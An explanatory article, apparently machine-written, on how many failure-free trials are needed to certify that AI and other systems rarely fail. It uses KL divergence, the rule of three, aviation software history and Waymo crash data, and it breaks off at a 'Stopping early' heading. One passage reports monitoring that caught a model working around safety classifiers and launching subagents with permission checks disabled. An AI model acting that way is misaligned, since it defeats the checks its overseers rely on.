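# How Many Tests It Takes to Certify That a Learned System Rarely Fails: Lower Bounds from KL Divergence and Pinsker's Inequality

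## What it means to certify that a system rarely fails

To certify that a system rarely fails is to show, by testing, that its probability of failure is below a stated limit. For example, a developer might claim that an AI assistant gives a dangerous answer less than once in 10,000 requests. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), every safety-critical field sets target probabilities for catastrophic failures, and developers of language models have begun to publish similar figures. Showing that a system fails less than once in N uses takes on the order of N tests, so a limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many tests. No method of analyzing the results can avoid this requirement, as can be proved using two measures of how much two probability distributions differ, total variation distance and KL divergence. But the claim about the assistant isn't yet specific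 enough to test.

### What the claim leaves open

The vaguest word in the claim is "dangerous". In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Their definition of failure covers more than the final answer. They count an AI agent as failing if it reaches a correct result through unauthorized actions, and as succeeding if it notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a human.

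Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much these choices matter. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and graded strictly, so many answers that discouraged drug use still counted as failures because they contained procedural detail. The failure rate was 5.33% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before the user's text) and 0.47% with the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product, an elevenfold difference with the same underlying model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes more generally that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone. It also depends on how the testers provoke the harm, how they score it, which threat they have in mind and how they sample.

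The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* puts the set-up into symbols. A system $M$ receives an input $x$ from a distribution $D$, and a detector $C$ returns 1 if the output $M(x)$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is then

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big].$$

Changing $D$ changes the failure rate even if the system and the detector stay the same. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use the operational profile, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole method on it. For the assistant, "requests" might mean everything that users type or only the requests for something harmful, and a failure rate measured on the second group is a poor estimate of the rate on the first. Test inputs come from the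 test distribution, and inputs in actual use come from the deployment distribution. We assume for now that the two are the same.

A trial is one independent run of the system that testers score as a failure or not a failure. Trials are easy to miscount. Kaur's example is an older Anthropic disclosure about the model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the disclosure counted prompts. Users receive responses, so the failure rate per response matters to them, but nobody can calculate it from the published numbers. Kaur also warns about red-team campaigns, in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour. Someone who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each to the last reply, has run only one trial.

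Running a prompt once can mislead too, because language models answer with some randomness. The experiments in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt 100 times per setting. Even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove most of the randomness, about 5.5% of runs failed. A prompt that fails at this rate still gives three acceptable answers in a row 84% of the time. Repeating a prompt helps measure how often that prompt fails. For the claim about requests, the natural trial is a freshly drawn request answered once, so a hundred answers to one prompt do not count as a hundred trials.

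### The yes/no model and its two errors

With these choices made, each trial yields a 1 if the system fails and a 0 otherwise. A variable that equals 1 with probability $a$ and 0 with probability $1-a$ is called a Bernoulli variable. If $n$ trials are independent and share one failure rate, only the number of failures, not their order, carries information about that rate.

The model assumes that trials are independent, which is not true of every system. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues defend the assumption for an assistant that starts every task in a fresh session, but say it fails for agents whose memory or tools carry over from one task to the next. Testers can sometimes restore independence by counting everything between two resets as one trial, though this leaves far fewer trials. The model also fits some systems more naturally than others. A nuclear protection system acts only when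 called upon, so engineers speak of its probability of failure on demand. A controller that runs continuously has no separate demands to count, so a trial has to be a stretch of operation, such as an hour.

Three numbers complete the specification. The target rate $p$ is the highest failure rate the certificate allows, here 1 in 10,000. The false-certification probability $\delta$ is the chance that a system failing at rate $p$ or higher passes the test, and the confidence of the test is $1-\delta$. The false-rejection probability $\beta$ is the chance that the test rejects a system safe enough to pass.

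To limit $\beta$, we have to choose a failure rate below $p$ at which a system should usually pass. The chance of passing changes smoothly with the failure rate, so a system just below $p$ passes hardly more often than one at $p$, which almost never passes. Kaur calculates that if the test allows no failures, 29,956 trials hold $\delta$ below 5% for our target. This test has a 78% chance of rejecting a system that fails once in 20,000 uses, which is half the permitted rate. It still has about a 26% chance of rejecting a system that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate. A tester who finds this too harsh can allow a few failures, but must run more trials to keep $\delta$ the same.

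In a certificate with 95% confidence, the probability concerns the random sample and not the unknown failure rate, as Seldin (2026) points out for bounds of this type in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. A certified system therefore does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe. If every system a laboratory submits is bad, every certificate it receives is false, however small $\delta$ is.

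### Certifying, estimating and comparing

Certifying a system means determining only whether its failure rate is below $p$. People often confuse this with two related tasks that need quite different numbers of trials.

Estimating a failure rate means finding its value to within some margin. The observed share of failures in $n$ trials has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$ around the true rate $a$. For a true rate of $10^{-5}$ and a standard error of $10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that about ten million runs are needed. By Kaur's figures, certifying with 95% confidence that a rate is below $10^{-5}$ takes 299,572 failure-free trials, about 33 times fewer. But the certificate gives only an upper bound, so the true rate could be just under $10^{-5}$ or a thousand times lower.

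Comparing two systems means deciding which one fails less often. To detect a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability, Kaur needs about 3,679 prompts for each model, while 299 prompts without a failure are enough to certify that a single model fails less than 1% of the time. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to certify a new model but far too small to show that it improves on the old one. Mistaking an improvement for certification is more dangerous than the opposite error, because a model that fails half as often as its predecessor may still fail far too often. Much of the statistical advice on language-model testing concerns comparison. For example, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended analysing two models' results in pairs, question by question, which is good practice for ranking models but does not certify either of them.

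### Nines, and why an average hides them

Engineers count reliability in nines. A system with $k$ nines has a failure rate of $10^{-k}$, so three nines means 99.9% success and five nines means 99.999%. In a million requests, a system with three nines fails about 1,000 times and a system with five nines fails about 10 times. The claim about the assistant is that it has four nines.

These differences barely show up in average accuracy. Improving from 99.99% to 99.999% eliminates nine in ten failures but raises the average by only 0.009 percentage points. Kaur calculates that on a benchmark of 520 prompts, a system with a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ has a 94.9% chance of passing every prompt and a system with a tenth of that failure rate has a 99.5% chance, so we should expect a perfect score from either.

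Published scores have the same resolution problem. Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate of 0.47% in the consumer product is about 2.3 nines on Anthropic's set of harmful requests, and the stated margin of 0.08 percentage points is eight times the maximum failure rate for a four-nines claim. Small differences in failure rate do appear with enough runs. Kim and colleagues tested two small models on variants of one school arithmetic problem, with each trial decided by a majority vote of 16 answers. Both models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but one failed on 0.0254% of trials and the other on 0.0614%, a 2.4-fold difference that would be lost to rounding in an ordinary accuracy table.

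An average also combines harmless failures with dangerous ones. A model that makes harmless slips in 1% of its answers would have nearly the same accuracy whether it made dangerous errors in one answer in a thousand or one in a billion. The Alignment Research Center warns of a similar problem in training, where optimizing a system for average performance can fail to control rare events that do great harm.

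The average also depends on the population it is taken over. In its 2026 *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A certificate needs generalized accuracy, with the deployment distribution as the population.

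Some published figures look like four nines. Anthropic reported that its monitoring caught the same model working around safety classifiers, or launching subagents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This useful observation counts only what the monitors caught, and Anthropic did not present it as the result of a test with a stated $\delta$. For such cases, the checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sensibly recommends writing "observed rate" and reserving "probability" for calibrated estimates.

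### Two ways to measure how different two systems look

Whether a test can tell a good system from a bad one depends on how different their results look. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

The two forms, which *Asymptotically Optimal Bounds for Estimating H-Index in Sublinear Time* (2022) gives side by side, agree because the gap in probability is largest for the event containing every outcome more likely under $P$ than under $Q$. TV runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. Because "the system passes" is an event, the gap between a good system's chance of passing any test and a bad system's cannot exceed the TV between their distributions of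 test results. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) makes the same point in terms of errors: every test has a positive chance of being wrong unless the two distributions have essentially no outcomes in common.

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions, with the average taken under the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

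It measures how much evidence for $P$ over $Q$ an observation supplies on average when $P$ is the truth. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is never negative and has no upper limit, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value, as *Instance-Optimal Uniformity Testing and Tracking* (2025) notes. Its great convenience is that it adds up, so that $n$ independent trials have exactly $n$ times the KL divergence of one. TV follows no such simple rule. For two yes/no variables with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the formula becomes what Seldin calls the binary kl:

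$$\mathrm{kl}(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Now take two coins, a perfect one that never fails and a flawed one that fails with probability $p$. For a single toss the event on which they differ most is "failure", with probability 0 for one coin and $p$ for the other, so the TV is $p$. For KL the direction matters. If the perfect coin comes first, the failure term drops out (by convention $0\ln(0/p)=0$) and what remains is

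$$\mathrm{kl}(0,p)=-\ln(1-p)\approx p.$$

At $p=1/10{,}000$, each clean toss gives about 0.0001 nats of evidence that the coin is the perfect one. In the other direction, $\mathrm{kl}(p,0)$ contains the term $p\ln(p/0)$ and is infinite, because one failure rules out the perfect coin. But the TV between the two coins is only $1/10{,}000$, and the flawed coin takes 10,000 tosses on average to produce its first failure.

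Real systems are seldom perfect. If the acceptable system fails at rate $p/2$ instead of 0, both directions of the KL divergence become finite, at about $0.15p$ and $0.19p$ for small $p$. Each trial then gives much less evidence than the $p$ nats from a failure-free trial of a perfect system, so a test that must reliably pass systems only twice as good as the target needs many more trials.

### What a lower bound claims

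*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) defines the sample complexity of a testing problem as the smallest $n$ for which some test keeps both error probabilities within their limits. A test that works with 30,000 trials shows that the sample complexity is at most 30,000, but a better test might need only 3,000. A lower bound above 3,000 would rule that out, because it applies to every possible test.

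Pensia and colleagues use the two coins to show how the number of tosses needed can depend on which mistake is costly. Suppose that a bag holds mostly flawed coins and only a small fraction $\alpha$ of perfect ones. Identifying a randomly drawn coin with a tenth of the error of always answering "flawed" takes on the order of $\ln(1/\alpha)/p$ tosses, because there are so many flawed coins that could look perfect for a while. If the flawed coins are the rare ones, the corresponding task takes on the order of $1/p$ tosses, however small $\alpha$ is.

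"Every possible test" means any rule for turning the yes/no results of $n$ independent trials into a verdict, whether the rule is a simple count or a neural network. It excludes methods that use the system's internal activations or draw the inputs from a different distribution.

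## How many failure-free tests a claim needs

The simplest test runs $n$ trials and certifies the system only if none of them fails. A system with failure rate $a$ passes with probability $(1-a)^n$. This probability falls as $a$ rises, so of all the systems that ought to be refused, one that fails at exactly the target rate $p$ has the best chance of passing. Keeping the false-certification probability within $\delta$ therefore means requiring

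$$(1-p)^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

The denominator, $\mathrm{kl}(0,p)$, is the evidence that each failure-free trial supplies, roughly $p$ nats. The tester needs $\ln(1/\delta)$ nats in total, or about 3 for 95% confidence, so the number of trials is about $3/p$. No other test on the same kind of data can do much better, though that needs a separate proof.

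James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made this approximation familiar to doctors in 1983 as the "rule of three". They used it in the other direction, to bound a rate from a finished study. If none of $n$ patients suffers a side effect, then with 95% confidence its rate is at most about $3/n$. The exact bound is $1-\delta^{1/n}$ with $\delta=0.05$, which gives 25.9% instead of 30% for ten patients and 2.95% instead of 3% for a hundred.

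| Nines | Target rate | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Time for 95%, at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8.3 hours |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 3.5 days |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 35 days |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 29,957,322 | 46,051,700 | 11 months |
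| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 299,573,226 | 460,517,017 | 9.5 years |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 2,995,732,273 | 4,605,170,184 | 95 years |

Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra trials than raising the reliability claimed. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the number of trials from $3/p$ to $6.9/p$, while adding one more nine of reliability multiplies it by ten. Rejecting a bad system usually takes few trials, because the tester can stop at the first failure. A system that fails once in a hundred uses will, on average, fail a four-nines test at about the hundredth trial, whereas passing requires all 29,956 trials.

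### Allowing some failures

The four-nines test rejects many good systems, and Kaur's figures for it follow a general pattern. With $n=3/p$ tests, a system whose failure rate is $p/c$ passes with probability about $e^{-3/c}$, which is 22% for $c=2$ and 74% for $c=10$. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the certificate requires.

To tolerate a few failures, testers usually turn to the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose that $k$ of $n$ trials fail. The upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $a$ that solves

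$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}a^j(1-a)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures. If the true failure rate were above the solution, this probability would be below $\delta$, so the system is certified if the solution is at most $p$. With $k=0$, the equation reduces to the zero-failure rule. The bound uses the exact binomial distribution rather than the usual normal approximation, which is unreliable when the failure rate is close to zero.

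The bound is central to the method in *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026). The method is for buyers of control software trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) whose vendors won't reveal how it works. Each trial is one simulated episode, restarted from a fresh random state, and it fails if the software misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. The table gives the paper's minimum numbers of episodes for a target failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence. The last column adds the chance that software failing 2.5% of the time would pass.

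| Failures allowed | Episodes needed | Share of episodes that may fail | Chance of passing at a 2.5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% | 32% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% | 42% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% | 51% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% | 69% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% | 85% |

A tester who allows 100 failures needs 2,275 episodes, so up to 4.4% of them may fail. The same trade-off applies to the AI assistant's four-nines target. At 95% confidence, the test needs 29,956 trials if no failures are allowed, about 47,400 if one is allowed, and about 169,600 if ten are allowed. In return, an assistant that fails at half the permitted rate passes 31% of the time with one failure allowed and 77% with ten.

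The tester has to choose the row in advance. GS and colleagues suggest sampling adaptively, adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible, but their table does not account for this. Suppose a tester runs 45 episodes, sees one failure and extends the test to 77. Software that fails exactly 5% of the time then has two chances to pass, and its total probability of passing is 14.5%, not 10%. Allowing a second extension, to 105 episodes, raises that probability to almost 18%. Stopping early to reject a system does not raise it, but a test that can be extended after a failure needs stricter limits from the start.

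### Aircraft software

The best-known target in the field comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which asks for fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation in civil transport aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft carries many critical systems.

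In the same year two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what it would take to verify a target of this order. Software doesn't wear out, and a given program in a given state always responds to an input in the same way. The randomness comes from the inputs. If each input triggers a failure with probability $p$ and the program receives $K$ inputs an hour, the chance of a failure within $t$ hours is

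$$1-(1-p)^{Kt}\approx 1-e^{-Ktp}.$$

They took a maximum failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight and a control program that reads ten inputs a second. The permitted failure rate per input is then $2.78\times10^{-15}$. The average time to the first failure is $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years, for a single copy and 114 years for 10,000 copies running at once. The zero-failure rule at 95% confidence requires about three times as long, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

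Some critical software avoids this problem because it acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A flight-control program has to respond about ten times a second, so testers can't shorten its tests by skipping idle time.

Engineers had hoped to shorten the test with reliability-growth models. Programmers test a program until it fails, remove the bug and test again. The model then fits a curve to the intervals between failures to predict the failure rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli applied the idea to published data on six programs. In one of them, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd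 bug would be so rare that finding it would take an expected 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the expected time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates also rely on the model's most doubtful assumption, that a curve fitted to frequent failures still holds for failures many billions of times rarer.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. When the software averaged 289 time units between failures, testers had run it for 22 times that long, and when it averaged 1,054, they had run it for 70 times that long. Frequent bugs tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault,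 which could make the software worse by any amount. Strictly speaking, the repaired program is a different system, so its count of failure-free tests restarts at zero.

Redundancy looked more promising, because it works well for hardware. Three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is about $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, and each version needs only a feasible amount of testing. If the failures are not independent, the calculation no longer holds, and Butler and Finelli note that the hourly rate could be anything from zero to about 1%.

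Experiments soon gave reason to doubt independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence allows. One explanation that Littlewood and Strigini give is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a newly written version fails on input $x$. Two versions written without any contact then both fail on a random input with probability

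$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=(\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

and the variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. At the extreme, if one input in a million defeats every team, then all the versions fail together once in a million inputs and the extra versions add nothing.

Testing cannot show whether a particular set of versions is close enough to independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts a joint failure rate on the order of $10^{-10}$ per hour. If the true joint rate were $10^{-7}$, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failures. Ruling out the higher rate requires measuring joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. So although experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence for fairly unreliable programs,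 they cannot confirm it for highly reliable ones.

A different statistical philosophy doesn't help either. Littlewood and Strigini treated the failure rate as uncertain and asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another $t$ hours comes out as

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t},$$

so there is an even chance that the system will run for as long again as it already has. To expect a billion hours with even odds, one must first observe a billion hours. Anyone who wants to claim more has to bring strong evidence from outside the test.

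Regulators adapted in two ways. The avionics guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote dropped numerical requirements for software errors, because no available method could support them, and relied on good development practice instead. British nuclear guidance kept numerical claims but limited them, so that no safety case could assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes 29,956 demands without a failure, which a laboratory can manage. Designers who needed more reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The nuclear approach seems to us more honest, since somebody could check the published figure, but it can be used only where a separate mechanism can take over when the software fails.

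### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does better, it would have to cover

$$\frac{\ln 20}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

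without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven almost exactly that far. The company's safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Whether this mileage can support a claim depends on how rare the event is. The table below applies the rule to three kinds of crash. The injury crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates, and the 95% upper confidence bounds account for the crashes that occurred.

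| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to beat it | Waymo's crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | about 182 | 0.76 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | about 3 | 0.029 |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | 2 | 0.023 |

Waymo's cars have driven more than enough miles to compare their injury crash rates with those of human drivers. In its September 2026 statement on these data, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Even at the upper bounds on these rates, its cars have about a fifth of the human rate of injury crashes and less than a seventh of the human rate of serious ones. Sampling error is no longer a plausible explanation for gaps this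 large.

The remaining doubts are about the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's benchmark uses police records from the same areas, weighted towards the streets where its cars drive most. It leaves out freeways and cannot adjust for the time of day. People fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo scales up the human injury rate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, still more than three times Waymo's upper bound.

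The definition of a failure also matters. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, but only if something touched its car, because police records leave out vehicles that nobody hit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which reviewed 78 of the more serious crashes, describes an SUV driver who tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. If neither vehicle touched the Waymo, Waymo would not count a crash like this, even on a surface street.

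The 271.3 million miles did include deaths. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm's review, lists two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars before the end of June 2026. One was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco in January 2025. In the other, in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another vehicle then hit the rider. Nobody has established that a Waymo caused either death.

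With two fatal crashes, the upper bound is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the American death rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo would have needed roughly 580 million miles with only two such crashes to beat that rate. Excluding both crashes because other drivers were to blame would lower the bound to 1.10, still slightly above 1.09. It would also be unfair, because the human figure includes deaths in crashes that involved a blameless driver. The comparison with 1.09 is imperfect, though, because that figure is deaths per mile across all American roads, while Waymo's counts its own cars in fatal crashes on city streets. One death can involve several vehicles, so a matching human rate could well be higher. Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths, because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result.

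In August, a driver in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, as Ardary (2026) reported in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*. This was the third fatal crash on Reyes's list, but it belongs in a later calculation that also counts the miles driven since June. On November 16, a crash in Phoenix involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries, as Wong (2026) reported in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, so the number of deaths may have risen again.

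All these bounds treat the 271.3 million miles as trials of a single system, but Waymo changed its software and hardware many times over those miles. Waymo pools the miles because dividing them by release would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions, and it notes that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is reasonable for judging how the fleet has affected road safety so far, but it gives an average over past releases, which may not match the current release that passengers will ride with. A new release that had driven 20 million miles without a death would have an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

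Counting miles driven on an old release as evidence for a new one requires assuming that the update did not make the car more dangerous. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer one possible justification. If a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, catches most of the learned software's errors, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant when that software changes. They regard this as a first approximation, since an update also changes which errors the subsystem has to catch.

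A recent case shows why we shouldn't assume that even a safety fix works. Waymo issued a software recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road-safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the date when Waymo said all its cars had the new software.

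## Proving that no test can manage with fewer

Nobody can check every possible rule for turning test results into a verdict, so lower-bound proofs use only two systems, a good one that the test should pass and a bad one that it should reject. If the two produce similar results, any rule that reliably passes the good system will pass the bad one too often.

### The two-point argument

Let the good system fail at rate $p_0$ and the bad one at the target rate $p$, where $p_0<p$. The tester runs $n$ independent trials of one of them without knowing which. The good system must pass with probability at least $1-\beta$, and the bad one with probability at most $\delta$.

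How much evidence do the trials contain? For independent trials, the log-likelihood ratio of the whole sequence is the sum of the ratios for the single results, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The KL divergence between the good system's results and the bad system's is therefore

$$n\,\mathrm{kl}(p_0,p).$$

The verdict is a yes/no variable calculated from these results. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the good and the bad system pass. Sorting the possible results into those that earn a certificate and those that don't splits the divergence into three terms:

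$$n\,\mathrm{kl}(p_0,p)=\mathrm{kl}(a,b)+a\,K_{\text{pass}}+(1-a)\,K_{\text{refuse}}.$$

Here $K_{\text{pass}}$ is the divergence that remains between the two systems once we know that the results earned a certificate, and $K_{\text{refuse}}$ is the same for refusals. This is a case of the chain rule for KL divergence. Since no divergence is negative, dropping the last two terms gives

$$n\,\mathrm{kl}(p_0,p)\ \ge\ \mathrm{kl}(a,b).$$

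This is the data-processing inequality. Processing data can lose evidence but never create it. The inequality holds even for a rule that uses coin flips, because the coins behave the same way whichever system is under test.

The error limits require $a\ge1-\beta$ and $b\le\delta$. Moving $a$ and $b$ further apart only increases $\mathrm{kl}(a,b)$, so it is at least $\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\delta)$, and

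$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\delta)}{\mathrm{kl}(p_0,p)}.$$

The numerator is the evidence required for a verdict, which is 2.65 nats if both error probabilities are at most 5%. The denominator is the evidence that one trial supplies. A real test has to reject every system that fails at rate $p$ or higher, not just one. This only makes the task harder, so the bound still holds. A bad system with a failure rate above $p$ would be easier to distinguish from the good one, so it would give a weaker bound.

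Textbook proofs often end with a cruder step. Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, shows that the larger of the two error probabilities is at least a quarter of $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(p_0,p)}$, and derives a minimum of $\ln(1/8\delta)/\mathrm{kl}(p_0,p)$ trials when both errors are at most $\delta$. At $\delta = 5\%$ the numerator is 0.92 nats, about a third of 2.65, and at 12.5% it is zero. Both versions depend on the KL divergence in the same way, so the cruder one is good enough for showing how the required number of trials grows, but not for deciding how many to run.

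### If the good system never fails

Suppose that the good system is perfect and the test must always pass it, so that $p_0=0$ and $\beta=0$. Then $\mathrm{kl}(1,\delta)=\ln(1/\delta)$ and $\mathrm{kl}(0,p)=-\ln(1-p)$, and the bound becomes

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

The zero-failure rule uses exactly this many trials, so it is optimal. For the four-nines target at 95% confidence, the rule uses 29,956 trials, and no test that always passes a perfect system can certify the target with fewer.

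This case also has a proof without KL divergence. A perfect system always produces a clean record, so the test has to accept clean records. The bad system produces one with probability $(1-p)^n$, and that probability must not exceed $\delta$.

Allowing some false rejections barely reduces the number of trials needed. If the test may reject a perfect system 5% of the time, the KL bound falls to about 26,500 trials, but the true minimum is 29,443. A test can reach that minimum only by rejecting one failure-free record in twenty at random, which no developer would accept and which saves only 513 trials.

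The good system goes first in the divergence because the reverse order can give a useless bound. The data-processing inequality also holds with the bad system first, in the form $n\,\mathrm{kl}(p,p_0)\ge\mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\beta)$. But when $p_0=0$, the divergence $\mathrm{kl}(p,0)$ is infinite, as it was for the two coins, so a single trial satisfies the inequality. In *The Certification Exponent*, a study of how to certify that a new decision policy improves on an old one, Rui Wang (2026) also puts the system that deserves its certificate first, because this order governs the power of the test.

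### If the good system sometimes fails

Now let the good system fail at half the target rate, with both errors limited to 5%. For small $p$,

$$\mathrm{kl}(p/2,\,p)\approx\Big(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\ln2\Big)p\approx0.153\,p,$$

so the bound is $2.65/0.153p$, or about $17/p$. The reversed order is now finite too, but it gives only about $14/p$.

The table compares the bound with the smallest fixed-size test that meets both limits, for a target of 1 in 10,000. The fixed-size figures use the exact binomial distribution in the first row and its Poisson approximation in the others.

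| Good system's failure rate | Evidence per trial (nats) | KL lower bound on trials | Trials in the smallest fixed-size test | Failures that test allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00\,p$ | 26,500 | 29,956 | 0 |
| $p/10$ | $0.67\,p$ | 39,600 | 63,000 | 2 |
| $p/2$ | $0.153\,p$ | 172,700 | 314,000 | 22 |
| $0.9\,p$ | $0.0052\,p$ | 5.1 million | 10.3 million | about 975 |

The last row shows how many trials a test needs if it must reliably pass systems that only just meet the target. When $p_0$ is near $p$, the divergence is approximately $(p-p_0)^2/2p$, so halving the margin between the good system and the limit quadruples the number of trials.

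In the third row, the best fixed-size test needs 1.8 times as many trials as the bound. The gap comes from the two terms that the proof dropped. In 314,000 trials, the good system produces 4.8 nats of evidence on average, but the verdict requires only 2.65. A record with no failures favours the good system by 15.7 nats and a record with 22 failures favours it by less than half a nat, but the test certifies the system in both cases. Most runs end with more evidence than they need because the tester had to choose enough trials for the unlucky ones.

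This gap widens as the permitted errors shrink together. The online notes *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* prove that the error of a fixed-size test cannot fall faster, in the long run, than $e^{-nC}$, where $C$ is the Chernoff information,

$$C=\max_{0\le s\le1}\Big(-\ln\sum_x P(x)^{s}\,Q(x)^{1-s}\Big).$$

For rates of $p/2$ and $p$, the Chernoff information is about $0.043p$, less than a third of the KL divergence. When the two error probabilities are equal and very small, a fixed-size test therefore needs about 3.6 times the number of trials given by the KL bound.

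### Stopping early

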